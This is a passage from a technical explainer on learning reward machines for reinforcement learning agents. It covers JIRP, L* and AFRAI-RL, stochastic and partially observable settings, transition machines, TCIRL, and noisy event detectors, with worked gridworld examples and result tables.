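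The office has 9 × 12 = 108 cells. With a two-state machine, each episode would have to last 2^109 × 3 − 1 steps, or about 2 × 10³³. At a billion steps per second, one episode would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ years. Xu and colleagues used 1,000 steps in their office experiments.

Much shorter episodes are enough. Each step has a combination of the agent's cell, the true machine's state and the hypothesis's state. If each machine has two states, there are at most 108 × 2 × 2 = 432 combinations. The shortest route to an error never repeats a combination, since cutting out the loop would make it shorter. So if the hypothesis is wrong on any attainable sequence, the agent can discover this within 432 steps. For machines with k states the limit is 108k² steps, so episodes of 1,000 steps are certain to be long enough for machines with up to three states, but some of the office tasks need more than three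 states.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem doesn't specify how many episodes the agent needs. If the agent explores with ε = 0.1 and has four actions, it takes any particular action that it currently considers inferior with probability 0.025. If an error shows up only after ten such actions in a row, the chance of finding it in a given attempt is about 10⁻¹⁶. The theorem shows that JIRP can recover from any wrong machine, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine is correct after a finite amount of training.

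An agent using ordinary Q-learning only has to try every action in every state. When rewards are non-Markovian, it also has to try actions in different orders. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, point out that Q-learning tends to discourage this, because once the agent has earned a reward, it reinforces the actions that led to it and keeps repeating the same path. Repeating the path is good for collecting that reward but produces poor data for learning the machine.

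### Before the first reward

Until the agent earns its first reward, its hypothesis is a one-state machine that always outputs 0. Every real and imagined reward in QRM's updates is then 0, so the Q-values give the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

This is an extreme case of a machine that predicts too little reward, which is harder to correct than one that predicts too much. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) proved that an agent following the best policy for its hypothesis will either earn the predicted average reward in the long run or find a counterexample. An agent that wrongly expects a reward at the office will go there and discover the error, but it has no reason to go if it wrongly expects nothing there.

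Their remedy uses advice from a person who knows roughly how much reward is achievable. For example, if this person knows that the agent can deliver a coffee in at most 19 steps and then reset the environment in one more, the agent should be able to average at least 0.05 reward per step. If the best policy for its hypothesis is worth less than that, the hypothesis must be wrong, and the agent acts completely at random until it finds a counterexample. Provided the person's figure is not too high, the agent eventually learns a machine whose best policy is worth at least that much. However, the advice doesn't help the agent decide where to look for counterexamples. The method also assumes that the agent knows the environment's transition probabilities and can reset it at any time.

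A person can also give advice about the machine itself, such as that no sequence without coffee earns a reward. A learner that uses a SAT solver could add this advice to its formula as a constraint. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* lists a 2021 method by Neider and colleagues that learns with advice from a user.

Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards, can use the hypothesis machine. Each machine state u gets a number Φ(u) that represents how close it is to success, and each step from u to u′ adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward. If Φ is 1 for "has coffee" and 0 for the initial and terminal states, with γ = 0.9, the additional rewards on the four-step walk to the coffee machine and then the office are 0.9, −0.1, −0.1 and −1. After discounting, they add up to 0, so the agent is rewarded immediately for finding coffee but the total value of the walk doesn't change.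 Even if the hypothesis is wrong, this kind of shaping doesn't change which policy is best, although it may misdirect the agent for a while.

Shaping can't help the agent find the first reward, because a one-state machine has no progress to reward. To find it, the agent needs a person's advice, luck, or a bonus for reaching new objects, like the one in DeepSynth. Shaping becomes useful once a success has given the machine more states. Parac and colleagues use a form of shaping with machines that the agent is still learning.

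### Machines that leave out a necessary step

Suppose the office lies at the end of a corridor and the only coffee machine stands in the middle, so the agent can't reach the office without getting coffee. The true reward machine still has two states, but a one-state machine that rewards {office} fits every trace the agent can produce. A learner that picks the smallest machine that fits will choose it and leave out the coffee. This is called overgeneralisation, because the learned machine rewards sequences that should earn nothing.

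The mistake is harmless in this building. The two machines differ only on unattainable sequences, so they have the same optimal policy. JIRP's theorem allows such differences, and more exploration can't remove them.

If someone then opens a second door to the office, the agent can reach {office} without coffee. An agent that relies on the one-state machine will take the new door if it is closer. If the agent still receives the true rewards and keeps learning, its first visit without coffee produces a counterexample that it can use to correct the machine. If it uses the learned machine in place of the true rewards, it will keep arriving without coffee. So a machine that is reliable in one environment may not be safe to reuse in another, even when the task is the same.

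Overgeneralisation also happens when the agent could produce the missing sequences but rarely tries them. Parac and colleagues describe how a nearly optimal agent collects successful traces along a single path and few others. They add two kinds of artificial examples.

The first kind comes from cutting successful and failed traces short. If {coffee}, {office} completes the task, then {coffee} alone is an example of an incomplete trace. This example rules out a reward machine that counts the task as done when the agent reaches the coffee machine. It doesn't rule out the machine that ignores coffee, since {office} alone is not the beginning of the successful trace.

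The second kind comes from the current machine. The algorithm lists every path through the machine to success or failure, removes steps from each path in every possible way, and uses the machine to label the resulting traces. From the path "coffee, then office", it generates {coffee} and {office}, both labeled incomplete. {office} is the negative example that stops a later machine from dropping the coffee requirement. But this works only if the current machine already requires coffee. A machine that rewards every office visit would label {office} a success, and the generated example would reinforce the mistake. The technique therefore preserves what the agent has learned but adds nothing new about the task. In the corridor, the missing negative example has to come from someone who knows the task or from another building.

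### Asking questions with L*

JIRP waits for counterexamples to turn up. An alternative is to work out which sequences would be most informative and then try them. The classic algorithm for this is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns a finite-state machine by asking a teacher two kinds of questions:

- A membership query gives the teacher an input sequence and asks for the output. For a reward machine, this means asking which rewards a label sequence earns.
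- An equivalence query gives the teacher a hypothesis machine and asks whether it is correct. If not, the teacher provides a counterexample.

L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a sequence of labels, and each column for a possible continuation. Each entry is the reward for the last step of the continuation. If two rows differ in any entry, their sequences must lead to different machine states.

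Take a task in which only the first coffee delivery of an episode earns a reward of 1, and ignore all labels except {coffee} and {office}. L* starts with the first two columns of this table and adds the third later:

| Sequence so far | then coffee | then office | then coffee, office |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| coffee | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| office | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| coffee, coffee | 0 | 1 | 1 |
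| coffee, office | 0 | 0 | 0 |

1. L* begins with one state, for "nothing", and checks where each label leads. In the first two columns, the row for "office" is the same as the row for "nothing", but the row for "coffee" is different. The table is not "closed", meaning that a label leads to a row that matches no existing state. L* makes "coffee" a second state.
2. It then checks where the labels lead from there. "Coffee, coffee" matches "coffee", and "coffee, office" matches "nothing". The table is now closed, and L* builds a two-state machine in which the agent returns to the start after each delivery.
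3. This machine gives a reward for every delivery, so the answer to the equivalence query is no. The teacher gives the counterexample coffee, office, coffee, office, which earns 0, 1, 0, 0 instead of 0, 1, 0, 1.
4. L* adds the counterexample and its beginnings as rows. "Nothing" and "coffee, office" still look the same, but they no longer match after one more coffee, because a visit to the office then earns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The table is not "consistent". L* adds the third column, which separates the two rows and gives a third state for "already delivered". The new machine is correct.

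The number of queries is polynomial in the number of labels, the number of machine states and the length of the longest counterexample. Finding the smallest machine for a fixed set of traces is NP-complete, so asking queries makes the problem much easier, but it is difficult to find a teacher to answer them. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) replaces membership queries with preference queries, and a human expert can also act as the teacher. An agent without a teacher has to get the answers from the environment.

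### Answering the questions by acting

Equivalence queries are easier than membership queries. The agent acts on its hypothesis until a reward contradicts it, as in JIRP. It can never confirm that the hypothesis is correct, only accumulate episodes without a counterexample. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that membership queries have no such natural counterpart. The agent has to produce the requested label sequence itself and record the rewards.

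Researchers have tried three ways to do this. Gaon and Brafman's agent tries to take the next action in the query and starts again in a later episode if something goes wrong. They proved that the method converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying until it succeeds. But in their experiments, the agent gave up after a fixed number of attempts and recorded the answer as "no reward".

Rens and colleagues treat each query as a planning problem. Since their agent knows the transition probabilities, it can calculate the policy most likely to produce the queried sequence. If the policy succeeds with probability α per attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. Alternatively, the agent can minimise the expected number of steps, including resets. An off-the-shelf program can compute either policy in polynomial time.

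In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) don't assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. Their method, AFRAI-RL, builds a small temporary reward machine for each query. This machine gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever the next label in the requested sequence occurs, and the agent uses Q-learning to learn how to produce the sequence. It keeps a separate set of Q-functions for the real task. If the agent fails for 500 episodes, it provisionally records a "no" in the table, but it corrects the entry if it comes across the sequence later.

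AFRAI-RL has the same convergence guarantee as JIRP, with the same bound on episode length. The researchers compared the two methods, with JIRP using a SAT solver, over ten runs per task. The table shows the average number of training steps before the policy became optimal:

| Task | Training limit | AFRAI-RL | JIRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: visit A, B, A, C | 1 million | 0.2 million | not reached |
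| Office: visit B, C, A repeatedly | 2 million | 1.8 million | not reached |
| Office: visit C, B, A, B, C, A | 6 million | 4.0 million | 4.5 million |
| Crafting: make a hammer | 400,000 | 190,000 | not reached |
| Crafting: make a spear | 250,000 | 170,000 | not reached |

These results favour asking questions, but it is hard to tell by how much. JIRP succeeded only on the task with the longest training limit, so it may have run out of time on the others. On the task where both methods succeeded, AFRAI-RL needed about 11% fewer steps. Xu and colleagues describe their method as at worst "88.8% faster", but that figure seems to be the ratio of 4.0 to 4.5 rather than the reduction in steps.

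### What random actions cost

Queries take more attempts when actions don't always work. Suppose a query requires ten specific moves in a row and any slip spoils the attempt. If each move works 90% of the time, as in the office experiments, the agent succeeds in 35% of attempts and needs about three on average. If each move works 60% of the time, the agent needs about 165 attempts on average for ten moves and about 27,000 for 20.

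Gaon and Brafman compared L* with EDSM, a state-merging algorithm that, much like RPNI, learns passively from stored traces. In their first environment, the agent chose between several levers and got a reward for certain patterns, such as pulling lever 1 four times and then lever 3. Nothing was random, so the agent could answer any membership query at once, and L* performed much better than EDSM.

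The second environment was a 5-by-5 grid in which a robot cleaned up stains and picked fruit, and each action worked only 60% of the time. When the robot got a reward for picking fruit after cleaning up all the stains, L* made hardly any progress in 25 million steps. The agent could rarely produce the sequences that L* queried, and L* built a large automaton that overfitted the map. With the better of two reinforcement learning algorithms, EDSM came close to the optimal policy after about 8 million steps. L* also did poorly when the same reward arrived three steps late. But when the reward was for picking fruit immediately after two moves to the right, L* led to an optimal policy after about 10 million steps, while EDSM got stuck on a worse one. L* thus seems to suit short patterns that the agent can reproduce.

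Unreliable actions are less of a problem when failures don't change the label sequence. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, tested L* on a treasure hunt in which the agent had to get a map, find equipment or a guide, collect the treasure and sell it. A failed action left the agent where it was, and steps without an event were left out of the sequence, so the agent could try again. It learned the correct machine in all ten trials at each of three reliability levels. It averaged 244 query attempts when actions worked 75% of the time, 341 at 85% and 244 at 95%, with no clear trend.

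The agent also has to decide when to give up, because L* may query a sequence the agent can't produce. Rens and Raskin point out that any answer will do in that case, since the agent will never need it in that environment. This is harmless for the same reason as leaving out the coffee in the corridor, and carries the same risk if the map changes. But an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't distinguish an impossible sequence from an unlikely one. If it wrongly records "no reward" for an unlikely one, L* may add machine states to account for the error. AFRAI-RL can revise its answers, which is an important safeguard against such errors.

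### Rewards with random noise

When rewards are noisy, traces with the same labels can have different rewards. The agent must then also explore to learn whether a reward differs between two visits because of chance or because of something that happened earlier. Gaon and Brafman note that this is difficult to tell.

Corazza, Gavran and Neider addressed this in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2022). A stochastic reward machine changes state like an ordinary one but outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. For example, delivering coffee might earn a reward anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The optimal policy depends only on the average rewards, so the learner doesn't have to find the exact distributions.

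Their algorithm, SRMI, needs to know the largest possible deviation from the average, ε_c. A trace fits the machine if every reward is within ε_c of the average that the machine gives for that step. Suppose that ε_c is 0.1 and the machine gives 0.95 for delivering coffee:

- If the agent receives 1.08, the trace is a counterexample, because the difference is 0.13. But an average of 1.0 would fit both rewards, so SRMI changes the number and leaves the machine's structure alone.
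- If the agent visits the office without coffee and receives 0, no single average is within 0.1 of both 0 and 0.95. If the machine doesn't yet distinguish the two situations, SRMI has to infer a new one with a separate state for having coffee.

To infer a new machine, SRMI extends JIRP's formula with real-valued variables for the averages and again looks for the machine with the fewest states. It then improves its estimates using all its recorded traces. The researchers proved that SRMI converges to an optimal policy, provided the noise doesn't hide the difference between two rewards with different averages. For example, SRMI can't reliably distinguish a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 from one between 0 and 1, since every value of the first could also come from the second.

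The experiments compared SRMI with JIRP and with a simpler method that repeats each counterexample and averages the rewards, with ten runs each. In a mining task, the agent had to find equipment, collect gold or platinum and take it to a market where prices varied. SRMI reached an optimal policy faster than the averaging method, which repeated each counterexample 20 times. JIRP ran out of time trying to infer larger and larger machines.

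In a farming task, the agent had to plant, water, harvest and sell while the condition of the field changed at random. The averaging method needed only five repetitions of a sequence here, but the agent almost never saw the same sequence twice, so the method got stuck collecting repetitions. SRMI learned the optimal policy, and JIRP timed out again. When the researchers removed the noise, all three methods did equally well in both tasks, so allowing for noise did not hurt performance.

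SRMI's main practical requirement is a reliable value for ε_c. Corazza and colleagues suggest that it could come from a sensor's specified measurement error. If the value is too small, the machine will still grow to fit noise. If it is too large, the learner may treat different rewards as the same.

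## How is a reward machine learned when the agent cannot see the whole situation?

In the office gridworld, the agent always sees its own cell and nothing else in the office changes, so it only has to remember its progress on the task. In a partially observable environment, it may also have to remember things that are out of sight, such as what was in the room it just left. A reward machine can then predict every reward correctly and still be useless to the agent.

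### The cookie domain

*Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the "cookie domain". A hallway connects an orange, a green and a blue room. When the agent presses a button in the orange room, a cookie appears at random in the green or the blue room. Eating the cookie earns a reward of 1, and the agent can then press the button again. Pressing it before eating the cookie replaces that cookie with a new one, again placed at random. The agent sees only the room it is in, so it can't see the cookie from the hallway. The labels tell it which room it is in, whether there is a cookie there, and whether it has just pressed the button or eaten a cookie.

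The smallest machine that predicts the rewards has one state and outputs 1 when the label includes "ate a cookie" and 0 otherwise. JIRP would settle on this machine after a few counterexamples and then find no more, because the machine predicts every reward correctly. In the hallway, the agent should go to the orange room if it hasn't pressed the button, and to the blue room if it has pressed the button and found the green room empty. But a one-state machine provides no memory, so the agent can't tell these situations apart.

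A more useful machine has four states:

- u₀: there is no cookie
- u₁: there is a cookie in the green or the blue room
- u₂: the cookie is in the green room
- u₃: the cookie is in the blue room

Pressing the button moves the machine to u₁. From there, it moves to u₂ if the agent sees a cookie in the green room or finds the blue room empty, and to u₃ if the agent sees a cookie in the blue room or finds the green room empty. Eating the cookie returns the machine to u₀. This machine outputs the same rewards as the one-state machine, so a learner cannot identify it as better from reward data alone.

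The learner could instead look for the machine whose best policy receives the most reward. Three states are enough for such a machine: one for pressing the button, one for looking in the blue room and one for looking in the green room. But the learner would have to work out the best policy for every machine it considers. Toro Icarte and colleagues thought this would take too much computation, so they looked for machines that help predict what the agent will observe next.

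### Perfect reward machines

The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation o instead of the state s, with probability ω(o | s). A reward machine is "perfect" for a POMDP if the following holds for every history that any policy can produce:

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ)

Here uₜ is the machine state at time t. The equation means that the current observation, machine state and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. The four-state cookie machine is perfect, but the one-state machine isn't, because its state can't record that the agent found the green room empty and that the cookie must therefore be in the blue room.

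Toro Icarte and colleagues proved two results about perfect machines. One uses the idea of a belief state b, which gives the probability of each environment state in view of everything the agent has observed. After action a and observation o′, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ ω(o′ | s′) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum runs over the states s. If both rooms are equally likely, the agent's belief after pressing the button is ½ for green and ½ for blue. An empty green room has probability 0 if the cookie is there, so seeing one moves all the probability to blue. Only four beliefs about the cookie are possible, and they correspond to the four machine states.

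A perfect machine exists if the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. The proof builds a machine with one state per belief, which works because the next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation. The labels must identify every action and observation, so there may be no perfect machine if the set of events is less detailed. There may also be none if the agent has a noisy sensor, since each reading can shift the probabilities slightly and produce infinitely many beliefs.

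They also proved that the best policy based only on the observation and the state of a perfect machine is optimal for the original task. The rest of the history can't improve the agent's predictions, so it can't improve the agent's decisions either.

### Counting what can happen next

Testing directly whether a machine is perfect would require training a model to predict observations, which takes a lot of computation if they are images. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a simpler test based on labels. For each machine state u and label ℓ, let N(u, ℓ) be the set of labels that came next after u and ℓ occurred together in the recorded traces. If the machine state carries useful information, it rules out some possible next labels and makes these sets smaller.

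Suppose the learner treats all labels in N(u, ℓ) as equally likely. Each step of a trace then has probability 1/|N(u, ℓ)|, where |N(u, ℓ)| is the number of labels in the set. The probability of all the traces together is the product of these fractions. Maximising that product is the same as minimising the sum of the logarithms:

minimise Σ log |N(uₜ, ℓₜ)|

The sum runs over all steps of all traces. The learner looks for the machine with the lowest sum among those with at most a given number of states. Without this limit, it could lower the sum by memorising the traces.

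Here are four short traces from the cookie domain. They start in the orange room and leave out any further steps there after the agent presses the button:

1. orange, button, hallway, green, hallway, blue with cookie
2. orange, button, hallway, blue, hallway, green with cookie
3. orange, button, hallway, green with cookie
4. orange, button, hallway, blue with cookie

The hallway is the only label here with more than one possible successor. With a one-state machine, four labels can follow it: green or blue, each with or without a cookie. The agent leaves the hallway six times, so the value to be minimized is 6 × log 4, or about 8.3 with natural logarithms.

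With the four-state machine, the first departure from the hallway in each trace happens in u₁, where the same four labels can follow. The second departure in trace 1 happens in u₃ and always leads to a cookie in the blue room, so it adds log 1 = 0. The second departure in trace 2 happens in u₂ and also adds 0. The total is 4 × log 4, or about 5.5, so the learner selects the machine with memory.

The advantage remains when the agent explores more widely. Without memory, five labels can follow the hallway once the agent has tried everything, because it may also go to the orange room. In u₀, u₂ and u₃, only three can. In u₃, for example, they are orange, green without a cookie and blue with a cookie.

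This search does not use rewards. The learner sets the machine's rewards afterwards by averaging the rewards it received for each machine state and label. In the search for a minimal machine in a fully visible task, by contrast, rewards are the only reason to add a state.

Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that any perfect machine within the size limit minimizes the learning objective, given unlimited traces and an agent that has some minimum chance of taking each action. An imperfect machine can sometimes minimize it too.

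### Exact solvers and local search

*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) extended this work and compared four ways to find the best machine. Two were exact methods, integer linear programming and constraint programming, which can find an optimal machine and prove it is optimal, given enough time. The other two were forms of local search.

Local search starts from a random machine and scores its neighbours, which are the machines that differ from it in one transition. It moves to the best neighbour and repeats until no neighbour is better, then restarts from another random machine. Tabu search instead keeps a list of recent machines and moves to the best neighbour not on the list, even if that neighbour is worse than the current machine. This lets it move on from a machine that has no better neighbour without restarting.

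To reduce the work, the researchers removed consecutive repetitions of the same label, such as those produced while an agent spends many steps in the hallway. This shortened a million steps in the cookie domain to about 49,000 labels. It is safe only if the repetitions contain no useful information, which isn't true in a task where the agent has to wait for a certain number of steps. The learner also has to ensure that repeating a label doesn't change the machine's state, since the agent will still encounter repetitions when it uses the machine.

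The comparison covered 120 problems from three domains, with machines limited to five or ten states. Each method had ten minutes per problem on 62 processor cores. The published results, added up by amount of data, show how often each method found the best machine, alone or tied with others.

| Steps of experience | Integer programming | Constraint programming | Local search with restarts | Tabu search |
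|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 of 30 | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 8 |

The exact methods did best on small problems but didn't scale to large ones. Local search did best on large problems, even though it was a simple Python program compared against commercial solvers. With a million steps from the hardest domain and up to ten states, local search found machines with an average objective value about 20% lower (lower is better) than those found by constraint programming. Tabu search came within 1% of local search on those problems.

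### Learning the machine and the policy together

The agent begins with 200,000 random steps and uses the traces to find a first machine. It then learns a policy whose input is the observation and the machine state. If a label appears that is not in N(u, ℓ), the agent adds the current trace to its data and searches again. It adopts the new machine only if its objective value is lower than the current machine's, and then learns a new policy from scratch. JIRP instead searches for a new machine when the agent receives an unexpected reward.

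QRM also needs a change, because in the cookie domain what the agent can experience depends on the machine state. If the agent enters the green room and sees a cookie, this can't have happened in u₀, where there is no cookie, or in u₃, where the cookie is in the blue room. The modified QRM therefore updates a machine state only if the new label is in that state's set N(u, ℓ). This removes impossible experiences, but not those that are possible in two states and more likely in one.

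Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the method in three gridworlds, each with three rooms and a hallway. The agent's moves failed 5% of the time.

- In the cookie domain, each episode lasted 5,000 steps, and the agent had to eat as many cookies as possible.
- In the symbol domain, the orange room showed one of three symbols, sometimes with an arrow. The agent had to go to the same symbol in the green or blue room, on the side the arrow indicated. It got a reward of 1 for the right symbol and −1 for a wrong one.
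- In the 2-keys domain, the agent had to open two doors to reach some coffee. Each door needed a different key, the keys were in random rooms, and the agent could carry only one at a time.

They ran the method 30 times per domain with a limit of ten machine states. For comparison, they trained three algorithms from 2016 and 2017 (A3C, ACER and PPO) that used an LSTM, a type of neural network with its own learned memory. A fourth baseline received the last ten observations, which was enough in principle because the shortest path between any two rooms took fewer than ten steps. All four baselines also received the labels.

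All of the baselines beat a random policy, but none made much progress. Agents whose machines were learned by local search reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and a nearly optimal one in the symbol domain. In the 2-keys domain, the agents that used the modified QRM learned considerably better policies than those that treated the machine state as another input. They also learned faster, but were less stable when the machine came from tabu search, perhaps because QRM depends more on the machine being correct.

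The graphs show the median result for the new method but the best result for each baseline, which favors the baselines. However, the domains suited the new method well, because each has a hallway that looks the same whatever the agent has seen before, and a person had chosen events that captured exactly what the agent needed to remember. The results are good evidence that a small reward machine can supply this kind of memory, but little evidence of how it would compare with more recent neural networks.

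### A hidden force

Toro Icarte and colleagues also describe a simple task in which their method can fail. An agent has to go up to reach a cookie, but an invisible force usually pulls it down when it tries. A button turns the force off or back on. The best plan is to press the button once and then go to the cookie.

A perfect machine for this task needs only two states, one for "force on" and one for "force off". But the force only makes reaching the cookie unlikely, so given enough data, the same labels will follow in both states. The sets N(u, ℓ) are then the same size, and the perfect machine scores no better than one without memory.

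Even if the agent found the perfect machine, the modified QRM would still use steps taken with the force on to update the Q-function for "force off", because the labels are possible in both states.

### A separate machine for the environment

More recent research separates memory for rewards from memory for the environment's dynamics (how it responds to actions). In *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Wu, Liu and Zhang use a separate machine for each. The machine for dynamics, called a "transition machine", reads labels and changes state like a reward machine but outputs the next observation instead of a reward.

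In their example, the agent has to fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. It sees only which area it is in. The smallest reward machine has two states, which track whether the agent has reached the toilet but not whether it has the key. The transition machine tracks the key, because going up from the corridor takes the agent into the locked room if it has the key and otherwise leaves the agent in the corridor. The policy receives the observation and the states of both machines.

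The learner converts each trace into two sets of examples, one with observations as outputs and one with rewards. It infers each machine with a version of RPNI, the state-merging algorithm. It infers the transition machine first, then adds that machine's state to the observations before inferring the reward machine. Suppose entering the locked room itself earned a reward. The same move from the corridor would then sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, and the reward machine would need its own state for the key if its input didn't include the transition machine's state.

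This makes a large difference to the size of the reward machine. In a random grid of 25 by 25 cells, the full method found a reward machine with two states. Without the transition machine's state, the reward machine grew to 15 states with 10,000 traces and to 218 with only 1,000. The method was also much faster than two earlier ones that infer a single automaton:

| Grid | Wu, Liu and Zhang | Integer linear programming | Hidden Markov model |
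|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.3 s | 5.3 s | 104 s |
| 4 × 4 | 3.9 s | about 5,500 s | over 6,000 s |
| 5 × 5 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

Wu, Liu and Zhang didn't include the local search of Toro Icarte and colleagues because, they say, its speed and quality depend on how it is tuned. Their own method works only in deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result. That excludes the cookie domain, where the cookie appears at random, and environments where a force works only most of the time. The method also depends on good traces, because it may merge states that it should keep separate if the data don't show the difference.

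### Finding what changed the probabilities

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) allows the environment's transitions to be random. Some sequence of events permanently changes their probabilities, and the agent can't see whether this has happened. The reward depends only on the latest step, so a reward machine would have no history to track.

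One of the two test environments is a simplified model of gene therapy. The agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with four gene sites and a medicine. At first, the patient's symptoms get worse with probability 0.75 at each step. Once the agent has visited sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, the symptoms improve with probability 0.75 instead. The medicine gives immediate relief but has side effects.

The TCIRL method infers an automaton that tracks whether the change has occurred. It uses JIRP's loop with a SAT solver, but its evidence comes from "markers", events that are possible only before the change or only after it. A rise in symptoms proves that the change hasn't happened yet, and a fall that the medicine couldn't have caused proves that it has. If a marker contradicts the current automaton, the episode is a counterexample.

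TCIRL provably eventually tracks the change correctly and learns an optimal policy if every wrong automaton conflicts with some marker that the agent can encounter. Episodes of |S| · n² steps are long enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and n is the number of states in the smallest correct automaton.

In the other test environment, the agent controls traffic lights and has to avoid a pattern of signals that attracts more traffic. The table shows average returns over 50 runs of 500,000 steps:

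| Environment | TCIRL | Q-learning without memory | Neural network with the last four observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy | 83.6 | 32.0 | 38.1 |
| Traffic lights | 64.2 | 21.2 | 46.1 |

By the end of training, TCIRL, which had to learn the automaton, scored only 0.1 points less in each environment than Q-learning that had the correct automaton from the start. In the gene therapy task, all 50 runs found exactly the right automaton.

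For TCIRL, Corazza and colleagues also describe an optional version of QRM's updates that shares experience from a step only among automaton states on the same side of the change. In the hidden-force task, this would prevent steps taken with the force on from updating the Q-function for "force off".

TCIRL can't solve that task as it stands, however, because it assumes a single permanent change and the button can turn the force back on. The task also has no obvious marker, because every move is possible with or without the force. Someone who understands the environment has to supply the markers, and they still test what is possible. A 2020 method by Abadi and Brafman comes closer. It groups histories by how often each next state follows them, so it could detect that moving up works more often after the agent has pressed the button. As Corazza and colleagues point out, the method needs many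 visits to similar histories and can separate them only approximately.

### When more data doesn't help

A learner that compares probabilities can still fail if the agent never tries the right action. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two models of a maze. In both, waiting produces the observation "left" or "right" with equal probability. Running to the end of the maze always repeats the first observation in one model, but produces "left" or "right" at random in the other, whatever came before.

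If the agent always waits, both models give its data the same probability. The agent reaches both memory states of the first model, one for each observation, but no amount of data collected this way can show whether that memory is real. A single run that ends in "right" after an initial "left" would rule out the first model.

Murjani and Patel's algorithm, PEC, takes two candidate models and the policy that collected the data. It runs the models side by side and checks every pair of states that the policy can reach together. The data can eventually distinguish the models if and only if, at one of these pairs, the models give different probabilities for the result of an action the policy sometimes takes. Applied to a policy with a wider choice of actions, PEC finds the shortest experiment that would distinguish the models. Its running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of state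 pairs, actions and observations.

A planned experiment can be far more informative than random exploration. Murjani and Patel tested this in a corridor where the agent had to take eight particular actions in a row, comparing 25 random episodes with 25 that followed the right sequence. The planned episodes favoured the correct model by about 10¹⁵ to 1, and the random ones typically by only 2.5 to 1. But PEC requires both candidate models in advance, so it can help an agent choose between two machines but not determine whether a third would explain the data equally well.

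## What happens when the event detectors make mistakes?

The methods described so far assume that every label is correct. This may be their most demanding assumption, since someone has to decide in advance which events matter and supply a reliable detector for each one. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), the labelling function "grounds" the machine, so the same machine rewards different behaviour if the detectors change.

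Choosing the events is difficult because, as *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* points out, the list has to be general enough to cover several tasks but specific enough for each. Detecting them is difficult too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car, which has to judge from cameras and laser sensors whether a pedestrian is crossing and what colour the traffic light is.

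### How false labels mislead the learner

A single wrong label can make the correct machine look wrong. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, use a small office with ten cells:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | start | coffee | | | |
| Bottom row | | obstacle | obstacle | office | |

The agent has to take coffee to the office without touching an obstacle. Suppose the detector wrongly reports an obstacle in the fourth cell of the top row. If the agent walks along the top row to that cell and then goes down, the labels are {coffee}, {}, {obstacle}, {office}, and the last step earns a reward of 1. If it turns down one cell earlier, it walks through a real obstacle and produces the same labels, but the reward is 0.

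The correct machine predicts 0 for both walks, so the first walk is a counterexample. No machine can fit both walks, because it would have to output both 0 and 1 for the same label sequence. JIRP keeps adding states until it finds a machine that fits, so it would search forever.

Some errors are harmless. If the agent may bring either coffee or water, a detector that mistakes water for coffee doesn't change any rewards.

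Errors that vary from visit to visit cause a different problem. Suppose the coffee detector occasionally misses the coffee machine. When it does, a successful delivery produces the trace {}, {}, {}, {office} with a final reward of 1, while a walk straight to the office produces {}, {office} with a reward of 0. The learner can fit both traces by adding states that count empty labels, and each further detection error may require more states. The resulting machine fits every trace but encodes the detector's mistakes along with the task.

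### Turning detections into probabilities

Prob-IRM ("probabilistic induction of reward machines") lets the learner leave some traces unexplained. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for gridworlds, with Q-values stored in tables. In October 2026, Parać and colleagues published a version that uses neural networks and also works in continuous environments.

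Like ISA, Prob-IRM learns from labels and from the outcome of each episode, which can be success, failure or neither. The labels may be wrong, but the agent must know the outcome for certain, for example because a person reports it. The rewards are fixed at 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise.

Each event has a detector with a known sensitivity, which is the chance that it reports an event that happened, and a known specificity, which is the chance that it stays silent when the event didn't happen. The agent combines these with the event's prior probability, using Bayes' rule. In the paper's example, two of the 108 office cells contain coffee machines, and both sensitivity and specificity are 0.99. If the detector reports coffee, the probability that there really is coffee is

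(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

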